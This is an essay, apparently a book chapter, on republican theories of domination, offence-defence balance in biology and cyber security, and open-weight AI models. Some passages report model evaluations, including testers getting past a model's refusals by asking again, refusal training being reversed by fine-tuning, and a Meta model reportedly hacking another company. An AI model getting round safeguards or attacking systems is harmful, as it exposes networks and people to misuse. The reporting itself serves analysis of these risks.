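Simpson makes the point with a variation on the kind master example. Three masters share a slave, and it takes two of them to interfere with him. One wants to interfere, but the other two refuse. Simpson thinks the two benevolent masters plainly dominate the slave, since he would suffer if either changed her mind.

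In Simpson's next case, all three masters are benevolent. He argues that the slave is still unfree because the slave would still be wise to keep them happy, which Pettit holds that free people don't have to do. It is hard to see why having three benevolent masters would make a slave free if having one doesn't.

Simpson's more realistic example is a young Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not two. An angry Brahmin looks around for someone to help attack him, and the young man's safety depends on whether any bystander joins in. If every villager came to reject caste, he would draw his water without a thought of danger. But only the villagers' convictions would have changed, and on Pettit's view convictions are not enough to prevent domination.

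Simpson calls this "polyadic" domination. A group, even one without a leader or organisation, dominates someone in this way if its members could interfere with him by acting together and nothing outside the group controls whether they do.

Pettit could reply that only a single agent can dominate anyone. Simpson considers a test, suggested by Kolodny, that would support this reply. The test is whether interference would happen if one agent decided to interfere and everyone else's intentions stayed the same. If all three masters are benevolent, the interference would not happen, because any one master who changed her mind would find no partner.

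But the same test implies that citizens cannot restrain their government, since no citizen could do it alone. It also implies that nobody on a beach can save a drowning swimmer if the rescue needs a human chain. Simpson thinks the people on the beach clearly have this power together, even before they link arms. He concludes that republicans face a dilemma. If people have a power whenever they could use it by coordinating, everyone is at the mercy of countless possible groups. If being able to coordinate is not enough, the people have no power over the state, and the state dominates them.

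Giving everyone an equal say doesn't solve the problem. If all the members of a gang vote on whom to attack and choose one of their own, having a vote doesn't protect that person. Simpson also denies that the danger is negligible. He thinks readers in rich, stable countries underestimate how easily people can join in violence, and he mentions that he was writing in Ahmedabad, an Indian city still marked by anti-Muslim riots from years earlier.

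Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with other people's power to interfere, and that it depends partly on their civic virtue, which he takes to include at least a moral commitment or sympathy that keeps people from attacking others when tempted. Many older republicans, including Machiavelli and Montesquieu, thought that good institutions could not work without virtue. A difficulty with Simpson's conclusion is that a slave might count as free if his master were virtuous enough. Simpson is sympathetic to the view that the wrong in that case is the slave's inferior status.

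### When a possible group has a real power

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) restate Simpson's argument in ten steps and reject only one, the claim that every possible team has a real ability to act. They agree that a people resisting its government acts as a team, without the permanent organisation of a company or a state, and that self-restraint, however virtuous, doesn't remove domination.

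Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could overpower her, though none could do so alone. Suppose two of them, who are strangers to each other, both want to attack her. They still can't do it together unless each knows what the other wants and knows that the other knows it too. They also need an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. Even asking is risky in a healthy society, because the other person will probably be horrified and may call the police.

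Lovett and Pettit call a group that meets these conditions a "capable" team. Such a team dominates someone if the only thing stopping it from interfering is that its members don't share a wish to. So the benevolent masters dominate their slave if they already know they could count on one another and have a plan. If they don't, the slave may still have good reason to fear them, because they could easily become a capable team. Lovett and Pettit accept this but say he then faces a risk of domination, which is a different complaint from being dominated.

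That may save their definition, but it doesn't help the slave much. If one conversation between his masters would put him in their power, he has nearly as much reason to flatter them as he had before. The reply is more convincing about the strangers in the park, who would find it much harder to coordinate.

Lovett and Pettit argue that the people can be a capable team against the government if everyone knows that protesters against an abuse of power would have wide support. Memories of successful resistance and civic groups that watch the government also help. The same habits should make it harder to organise an attack on an individual, because others would condemn whoever proposed one. Lovett and Pettit admit that people may lack the power to resist where the government intimidates them or where they don't care about politics.

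South Korea fits this description well. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, crowds gathered at the National Assembly, and enough members got inside to vote unanimously against the decree. Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. Koreans remembered the army's killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980 and the mass protests that led to free elections in 1987. They also had a plan in the constitution, which required the president to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly demanded it.

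In his 2026 paper on subordination, Pettit makes such plans central to his answer. A local council can work out a new response to whatever happens, whereas a team of lifeguards may have ready plans for only a few emergencies. He thinks the people are like the lifeguards, with plans for electing representatives and challenging officials but none for persecuting one of their neighbours. He borrows Lovett's example of drivers, who avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, though this doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together.

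But a group can use its ability to assemble for a new purpose. In January 2025, supporters of Yoon who thought his detention was unjust stormed the Seoul court that had approved it, and some went looking for the judge.

### Ingham and Lovett on collective action

In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) use game theory to explain why people who all want something may still be unable to do it. Suppose two villagers each value keeping the Dalit from the well at 10. Each loses 2 by joining an attack, which succeeds only if both join. If both join, each ends up with 8. If only one joins, he loses 2. Each therefore does best to do what he expects the other to do, so both attacking and both staying at home are stable outcomes.

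Ingham and Lovett say that a group has the ability to interfere only if its members would do so when each cared enough. Villagers who are certain nobody would join them lack this ability, however much they hate the man at the well. Ingham and Lovett call such people a mere multitude.

Ingham and Lovett apply this to two versions of Simpson's village. In one, everyone rejects caste and believes that everyone else does too. A villager who secretly changed his mind would expect no help, so the village doesn't dominate the Dalit. In the other, everyone knows that people in the area generally enforce caste rules. The villagers at the well are exceptions, but others don't know this, and the Dalit has to act as though they might attack. Ingham and Lovett conclude that he is dominated, even though nobody present wishes him harm.

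Their argument depends heavily on what people expect. In the example, a villager will join if he thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other will. A villager whose hatred is worth 100 to him needs only a 2% chance. Ingham and Lovett answer that some possible attackers can be ignored, in the sense that nobody would behave differently if everyone learned that no such person existed. A man who would attack with almost no hope of support may be one. Ignoring him seems reasonable in a peaceful village, but not where people already lock their doors against him.

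### Whether resistance is harder to organise than persecution

If the difficulty of coordinating protects individuals from their neighbours, it should also protect governments from their citizens. It may even protect governments better, since two people are enough to attack a jogger but restraining a government takes many. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups usually find it easier to act together than large ones.

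The law can change this by making some kinds of joint action more burdensome than others. In the table, success is worth 10 to each person, and each assumes the attempt will fail without him.

| Situation | Cost of joining | Chance that enough others join must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on an individual, tolerated by the village | 2 | 20% |
| Attack on an individual, punished by the courts | 12 | Nobody joins |
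| Protest against the government, protected by law | 2 | 20% |
| Protest against the government, met with arrests | 9 | 90% |

In a good constitutional state, attackers face the conditions in the second row and find it hard to coordinate, while people protesting abuses face those in the third and can coordinate fairly easily. Lovett and Pettit therefore seem right that people can have the power to resist the state without having the power to attack anyone at will. But the government runs the police and can try to move protesters into the fourth row when protest is most needed. Protesters then have to rely on expectations formed earlier, as the crowd in Seoul did.

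The table also makes protest look easier than it is. One person's participation rarely decides whether a mass protest succeeds, so a citizen who cares only about the result may stay home and let others take the risk. Ingham and Lovett therefore say that citizens need a sense of civic duty as well as confidence in one another. This concedes a good deal to Simpson, although their point is about people's willingness to resist the state and his was mainly about people's willingness to leave one another alone.

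Persecution and resistance can also draw on the same organisation. In November 1898, white residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, adopted a "White Declaration of Independence" against a city government that included Black officials. The next day, as many as 2,000 armed men burned the offices of a Black newspaper, forced the elected mayor and aldermen to resign, and killed Black residents. Estimates of the dead range from 14 to 60 or more. The attackers used the shared knowledge, planning and language of popular resistance against both a lawful government and their neighbours.

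Lovett and Pettit would say, correctly, that these men were a capable team and that Wilmington was not a healthy republic. But their reply to Simpson mostly concerns attacks on random individuals. Mobs seldom choose their victims at random, and the people who most need protection are those many of their neighbours already dislike.

Such a mob doesn't form partly because of the law and partly because of what people believe about one another's convictions. His neighbours' disapproval is an external obstacle for each would-be attacker, but for the town as a whole it is a kind of self-restraint, which Lovett and Pettit say cannot remove domination. Simpson therefore seems right that freedom depends on civic virtue. But this doesn't make the townspeople as dangerous as a master, because many of them would have to change their minds, and learn that others had too, whereas a master has to change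 only his own.

### When the people stop protecting someone

Kolodny further objected that if the people can restrain the state, they can also lift the restraint and let the state do the harm for them. Pettit replies that a plan for checking the government doesn't include a plan to stop checking it. He grants in a footnote that the people might persecute a group by leaving it unprotected, but treats this as a risk of domination, not domination itself.

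Pettit may be right that the people cannot jointly decide to lift the restraint, but they don't need to, because people can fail to protest without coordinating. Drivers can likewise stop giving cyclists enough room without a common plan. When the US government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their West Coast homes in 1942, few other Americans objected. The Supreme Court upheld the removals in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). On Pettit's account, the state dominated these people, not the public. That may be the right way to assign blame, but the people removed had still lost the protection that popular control was supposed to provide.

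Even a people that keeps its officials within the law has discretion, directly or through its representatives, over what the law should be. Ingham and Lovett leave open how republicans should respond. They suggest that republicans might accept this discretion as some degree of domination and limit it by making legislation difficult and rare, which would reduce flexibility. In 1942, Congress took about a month to back the removals of Japanese Americans with criminal penalties. A slower procedure might have given opponents time to organise, but it might also have delayed the 1988 law in which Congress apologised and granted each survivor $20,000.

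## Biology and cyber attack, where offence may outrun defence

People can restrain someone stronger by using a power of their own to protect themselves. Workers can strike, citizens can protest in large numbers, and Madison expected militiamen to outnumber any army the country could afford. Many capabilities offer no such protection. A woman who knows how to make a dangerous virus cannot use that knowledge to stop her neighbour from releasing one. She could threaten to retaliate with her own, but it might kill her family as well as his, and she might never find out who had attacked her.

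Finding flaws in software is different, because someone who finds one in her own system can repair it before anyone breaks in. Spreading a capability to many independent holders (diffusion) may therefore protect people in one field and endanger them in another. This matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) may give many people skills in both fields that once took years to learn.

### The balance of offence and defence

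The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. For invasions, Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of troops to beat $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1, and a defender who spends as much as her enemy is fairly safe. A technology is offence-dominant when attack is cheaper or easier than defence at a given level of spending and skill.

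Scholars disagree about how useful the idea of an offence-defence balance is. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether technology, geography and human factors add up to any meaningful balance that makes war more or less likely. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when offence has a middling advantage, because they pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When offence has a high advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. This result offers little reassurance about epidemics, because a successful biological attack might not stay small.

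The balance can also change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growing investment often helps attackers first, while there are gaps to exploit, and defenders later, once they can cover everything. For example, a wall along half a country's border is nearly useless because attackers can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as good.

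Their model of software works the same way. A system has a fixed number of hidden flaws, attackers and defenders search for them separately, and each side finds a random share. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. The table applies the model to a system with 100 flaws. Its last column adds an assumption that is not in the model, that defenders repair only half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them.

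| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders repair all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders repair half in time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 80 | 16 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

In the model, if defenders repair every flaw they find, attackers do best when each side finds half the flaws, and better tools beyond that point help defenders. If defenders repair only half of what they find, better tools keep helping attackers. The prediction that defence eventually wins therefore depends on repair as much as on discovery. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers add them all the time. However, automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders.

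Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is probably an exception to the pattern they describe. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship and the ship fires 10 interceptors, about 5 missiles get through. If both sides fire 100, about 50 get through. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors, partly because they would get in each other's way.

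They leave attacks with pathogens to later research, but their reasoning suggests what defenders would need. A vaccine against one virus closes only one gap, because an attacker can choose another virus. Defenders would do better with measures that work against many infections, such as clean indoor air. But most buildings lack such measures, so biology is probably still at the stage where growing investment by both sides favours the attacker.

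### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology were so destructive and easy to use that almost anyone could devastate a city. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

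Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the bomb. In his example, a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. Governments might have tried to ban physics or confiscate glass, but the secret would have spread anyway. He thinks extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

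The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

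- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It could hold even if attacks were difficult, provided a single success would do enough damage. He compares two projects that would each take a semi-skilled team of five a year. Most cities would probably survive if the team could make one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, but civilisation probably would not last more than a few years if the team could make a germ that kills billions from a single release.

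The apocalyptic residual is a problem for both remedies Pettit compared, because they rely mainly on deterrence. Neither a victim's revenge nor a court's sentence will deter an attacker who expects to die in the attack, so someone has to stop him before he acts.

Bostrom therefore concludes that the only general protection against easy mass destruction is extremely effective preventive policing. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in when it finds any. The system also monitors the officers. He also thinks states would need strong global governance, since a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else.

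He admits that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might end political progress for good. He doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. Republicans should be troubled by his claim that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. On Pettit's view, that superpower would dominate the world unless someone could hold it to account.

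The hypothesis also covers dangers from a few powerful actors. In one of Bostrom's cases, technology makes a nuclear first strike safe for whoever launches it, so two frightened states each have reason to attack. Surveillance of ordinary citizens would not prevent this, and he thinks such surveillance might make wars between states worse. Restricting dangerous technology to a few actors protects people only if something restrains those actors.

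### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each person who holds some dangerous capability independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If n people hold it, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ.

| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe each year | The same, if there is an even chance that the weapon works for nobody |
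|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 50% |

With 10,000 holders, the risk of a catastrophe reaches 63% over ten years. With a million, a catastrophe is almost certain in the first year, even though each holder is very unlikely to cause one.

The assumption that the holders are independent is doubtful, because they may all depend on the same recipe. In the last column, the recipe has a 50% chance of failing for everyone, and each holder's risk is doubled if it works, so the average risk per holder is unchanged. The total risk falls to 50% for a million holders but barely changes for 10,000. This kind of uncertainty therefore lowers the estimated risk of mass diffusion, but not to a safe level.

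One attack could also give other holders the idea, as Bostrom suggests, or frighten governments into stopping them. The figure of 1 in 100,000 would probably change too as the capability spread. The first 10,000 holders might be laboratory staff vetted by their employers, while the next million might include people who sought the capability because they wanted to hurt someone.

Good defences could offset a lot of diffusion. If defenders stopped 99 attempts out of 100, a million holders would be no more dangerous than 10,000 would be without defences. To bring the yearly risk down to 1%, defenders would have to stop 999 attempts out of 1,000. Few security measures work that well against people who can choose when and where to attack.

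A few holders are not necessarily safer, because they could use the capability to take control. Suppose five governments or companies have it and each has a 1 in 100 chance per year of seizing power over everyone else. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. On these figures, five holders would be safer than 10,000 but more dangerous than 1,000, provided the 1,000 could stop one another from taking over. If each of the five had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the yearly chance that at least one seized power would be about 0.5%, and five holders would be safest.

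Nobody has measured either probability, so we can't use the example to work out how many holders there should be. It does show that an intermediate number may be safest. The outcomes may also differ in how bad they are and how long they last. Survivors might rebuild after an epidemic, whereas a regime with overwhelming weapons and surveillance might never fall. Republicans would object to the five holders' unchecked power in any case.

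### Deudney on anarchy and hierarchy

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney builds a theory of security around these two dangers. He argues that republicans have always feared both anarchy, in which no authority stops people from attacking each other, and hierarchy, in which a ruler keeps order by subordinating everyone else. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an arrangement in which the parties restrain one another. In his account, people are secure when something restrains violence. Mountains, seas and primitive weapons once provided much of that restraint, but when technology removes it, people have to build other restraints.

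His main historical example is the American Union between 1787 and 1861. The Union had no monopoly on legitimate violence, so it was not quite a state, but its members had too little independence to count as separate countries. It combined the federal checks that Madison described with a kind of arms control among the states. It is mixed evidence for mutual restraint, because it protected slavery until it ended in the Civil War.

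Deudney thinks the area that needs such restraints has grown with the reach of weapons. Missiles that cross oceans in half an hour have made the whole planet as dangerous as a small region once was. He therefore argues for a world union in which governments bind one another and no central power could easily become a tyrant.

In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) sorts answers to the nuclear problem into three schools. The first would treat nuclear weapons much like other weapons and rely on better strategy. The second would keep the system of independent states but make deterrence safer through arms control. The third thinks survival requires a different world order, but its members disagree about whether that must be a world state, which some fear would become totalitarian and be hard to check. Deudney adds that the case for eliminating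 nuclear weapons became stronger once people saw that the weapons might leak to groups as small as gangs or cults.

This leakage is a problem for his own remedy. Two governments can inspect each other's missile silos and punish each other for cheating, but they can't inspect a cult that neither has heard of. States would have to watch their own populations on each other's behalf, which leads back towards the surveillance that Bostrom describes. Governments could at least use Deudney's theory to judge such a system, by checking whether anyone can restrain the people who run it.

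Others doubt that mutual restraint would be enough, or that anyone could bring it about. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, contrasts it with a school that insists on an authoritative world state. Takashi Inoguchi (2008), reviewing Deudney's *Bounding Power*, objected that Deudney doesn't explain how the world would establish such restraint without a great deal of violence or a rigid hierarchy. He asked who would persuade the nuclear states to give up their weapons. His objection seems fair, especially since Deudney himself reports that governments have let many of the Cold War's arms control agreements unravel.

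### What the evidence says about biology

A contagious disease can spread on its own after one successful release, while defenders have to make and deliver a dose of vaccine for each person they want to protect. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise the first widely tested vaccines until December. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic led to at least three million deaths in 2020.

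Even so, biological attacks have been rare and mostly unsuccessful. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but it repeatedly failed to make working biological weapons. It turned to a chemical weapon instead, releasing sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Its failure with biological weapons suggests that practical laboratory skill is a real barrier, though AI might lower it.

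The best test so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models, such as ChatGPT. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus in a laboratory.

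The study's main measure was the share of participants who completed the core sequence of tasks. This was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a difference well within the range of chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

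That range includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit. So few people in either group finished the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. The trial rules out the idea that mid-2025 models let most beginners do this work, which some people had feared, but it doesn't show that the models were useless. If AI raised the number of capable people from 10,000 to 14,000 in the earlier example, the yearly risk would rise from 9.5% to about 13%.

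Another study from early 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some tests they beat experts. The most likely reason for the difference is that people don't learn to keep cells alive or notice contamination by getting correct answers on a screen.

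Developers have released much stronger models since the summer of 2025, and these may be better at guiding people through practical work. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested beginners with models from 2026, so Hong's result is already an outdated guide to current risk. We can also learn little from the trial about trained biologists, who need less help with laboratory technique and might gain more from advice. A group like Aum Shinrikyo would be a more worrying user than a beginner.

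Limiting biological capability to approved people reduces the number of possible attackers, but doesn't ensure that those people are trustworthy. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist the government had trusted to work on defence at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later said that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

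Regulators have one advantage in biology that they lack in cyber security, because biological attackers need physical materials and often have to buy them. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. Most researchers could still work freely, and someone would have a chance to notice a dangerous order.

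### What the evidence says about cyber attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built simulated company networks for the models to attack. In one, a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling it. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which the institute's researchers published in March 2026, reports that models completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and 9.8 by February 2026, using the same amount of computation. Models also got further when the researchers let them work longer.

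In April 2026, the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could probably attack small, weakly protected networks by itself, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one. More capable models have come out since.

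These tests measure only offence. The same ability to find flaws can help defenders, so the outcome depends on who uses it and how fast they act. Mozilla reported in April 2026 that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. If defenders can find nearly all flaws before attackers do, they may reach the bottom row of the earlier table, where attackers have none left to use.

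Automated repair is improving as well. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average. Outside a contest, though, someone still has to install each working repair on every machine that runs the software.

People are much slower at repairing flaws. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations take about 55 days after a repair becomes available to fix half of the flaws that attackers are known to be using. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculated that attackers took an average of 5 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that software maintainers had fully repaired fewer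 than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Anthropic had reported many of them only recently, so the figure was bound to be low at first, but volunteers maintain much of the world's software and may struggle with thousands of reports at once.

The WannaCry attack shows the harm such delays can do. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the attack spread through computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. It relied on a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed in secret and that thieves had then stolen. Keeping knowledge of the flaw within one powerful agency had left everyone else exposed and had failed to stop others from obtaining it.

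The spread of AI that finds software flaws will therefore help some people much more than others. Mozilla can repair its browser and send the new version to users within days. A hospital may run equipment that nobody can update without switching it off, and the maker of an old router may have gone out of business. For people who depend on such equipment, the last column of the table is more realistic than the middle one. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected organisations so that they could repair important software. This head start helps only if they make the repairs before other developers, including those who release their models openly, catch up.

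Cyber attacks have so far killed far fewer people than pandemics have, and victims can often restore lost data from backups. This makes diffusion less dangerous than it is in biology. An attack that shut down electricity across a continent could still kill many people. But where most attacks are survivable, people have time to learn from them, and a 9.5% yearly risk of a week's disruption is far less serious than the same risk of a plague. Republicans therefore have a better reason to spread the ability to find software flaws than the ability to make viruses, as long as they also pay for repairs.

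### Spreading defensive technology first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed deliberately developing technologies that favour defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called this approach "d/acc", where "d" stands mainly for defensive and decentralised, and "acc" for acceleration. He argued that people are freer where defence is easy, citing Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep its independence and decentralised government.

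For biology, Buterin recommends better ventilation, ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine development. For software, he recommends more secure hardware and mathematical proofs that a program lacks certain flaws. He adds that, where possible, the protection should work without a central authority that decides who deserves it. Bostrom made a related proposal in 2002, to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

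Defensive technology such as air filters avoids the problem that Schmidt found in a town where everyone has an equal capacity to harm. An air filter protects its owner without giving her any power over others, whereas a gun protects her by letting her threaten them. Such technology reduces domination by private attackers without requiring her to trust the police. It also makes surveillance less necessary, because a society that can survive most attacks doesn't have to prevent every one.

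Favouring defence will be harder where the same tool serves both attack and defence. A program that finds software flaws can help its user repair or exploit them, and research on vaccines may involve studying dangerous viruses. Buterin's biological examples are more clearly defensive, but they are expensive, and someone who pays to filter the air in a school protects many people who contributed nothing. Left to themselves, people will therefore probably buy too little of this protection, which gives governments a larger part in the plan than its emphasis on decentralisation suggests. Bostrom also warns that for some technologies an adequate defence may always be much harder to build than the weapon.

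A defence held by only one side can be dangerous too, because a side that can block retaliation may attack with impunity. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Similarly, a government that had secretly vaccinated its soldiers could release a disease at less risk to itself. Buterin's proposal therefore depends on the defences reaching nearly everyone at about the same time.

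Buterin doubts that defence alone will be enough against very capable AI. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that governments might prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if the danger became acute. Large AI computers would contain a chip that let them run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would apply to every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down an enemy's machines without shutting down all the others.

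## Openly released AI models

A developer can spread an AI capability widely by publishing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The weights of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, stay on computers that the developer controls. People send their questions over the internet, and the developer can record or refuse them, raise the price or close an account.

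In Pettit's picture of a free choice, no doorkeeper has the power to close off any of a person's options. A closed developer resembles such a doorkeeper because it can cut off users' access to its model. Publishing the weights removes that power, but it also means that nobody can cut off an attacker's access.

### What a recipient gains and lacks

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 408 gigabytes. Yet two Apple desktop computers can run the model, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

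Someone who downloads an openly released model needs no account and can train it further on her own records without showing them to anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that no provider can change or withdraw the model once she has it. Her licence may still restrict what she does with it. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains that licence terms vary widely.

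She still lacks most of what the developer has. Two desktop computers may serve a small office, while a large developer can run many thousands of copies at once. She usually doesn't have the training data, so she can adjust the model but not rebuild it. She also has to wait for someone else to publish the next model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that users cannot plan around American open models because companies release them voluntarily and as one-offs. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that Meta had refused to publish Muse Spark's weights earlier in 2026, citing safety.

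### Why nobody can undo a release

A model's weights are stored as computer files, so anyone who has them can copy them. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers it approved. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it had no way to delete the copies people had already made.

Publishing a model also ends most safeguards. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and fix weaknesses as it finds them. Developers can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often reverse this with a little more training. When AISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber attacks, the model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026)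 argues that governments can still apply export controls after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

An open release cannot be undone, so a developer who is unsure whether a model is dangerous has good reason to wait, since it can still publish the model later. But the republican value of a release also depends on this permanence, because if Meta could take a model back from a terrorist, it could also take it back from a newspaper.

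### The case for openness and its critics

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, made an early case for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal to license the developers of the most powerful models. He argued that anyone with full access to such a model would be far more powerful than people who could use only the products built on it, so ambitious people would fight to control the few who had that access. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses, and he trusted society's many well-meaning members to defend it if they had the same tools as attackers.

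The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), considers open release of very powerful systems an even worse plan than relying on built-in safeguards. He expects AI to help terrorists without giving anyone a matching ability to stop them. This objection is stronger for biological viruses than for software flaws, which defenders can repair. Aguirre also fears that a handful of companies will gain too much power, but he would prevent anyone from building the most powerful systems, so fear of concentrated power doesn't by itself settle the case for release.

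Meta became the best-known corporate advocate of openness. In an open letter in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that open AI models would overtake closed ones, as the open operating system Linux had overtaken closed versions of Unix. He also argued that if everyone had similar models, large institutions could use their greater computing power to check small bad actors. That second argument should make republicans wary, because the same computing power would let those institutions overwhelm a small group that had done nothing wrong.

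The comparison with Linux is also less encouraging than it sounds. Linux runs most web servers, and Android, which is built on it, runs most of the world's phones. Anyone may copy Android's basic code, but Google controls the app store that most buyers outside China expect. In 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for forbidding phone makers who wanted that store to sell any phone with a version of Android it hadn't approved. Open software gave many companies a free alternative to Microsoft, but it did not end concentration in operating systems. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that open AI models won't end concentration by themselves either, because a few companies control the computing power, the data and the routes to customers.

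Zuckerberg returned to the subject in a long essay in August 2026. According to The American Conservative, he wrote that the balance of power would favour institutions over individuals if other companies led the field with AI built for governments and large organisations. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) quotes his objection to the idea that only "an extreme concentration of power" could make AI safe. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company.

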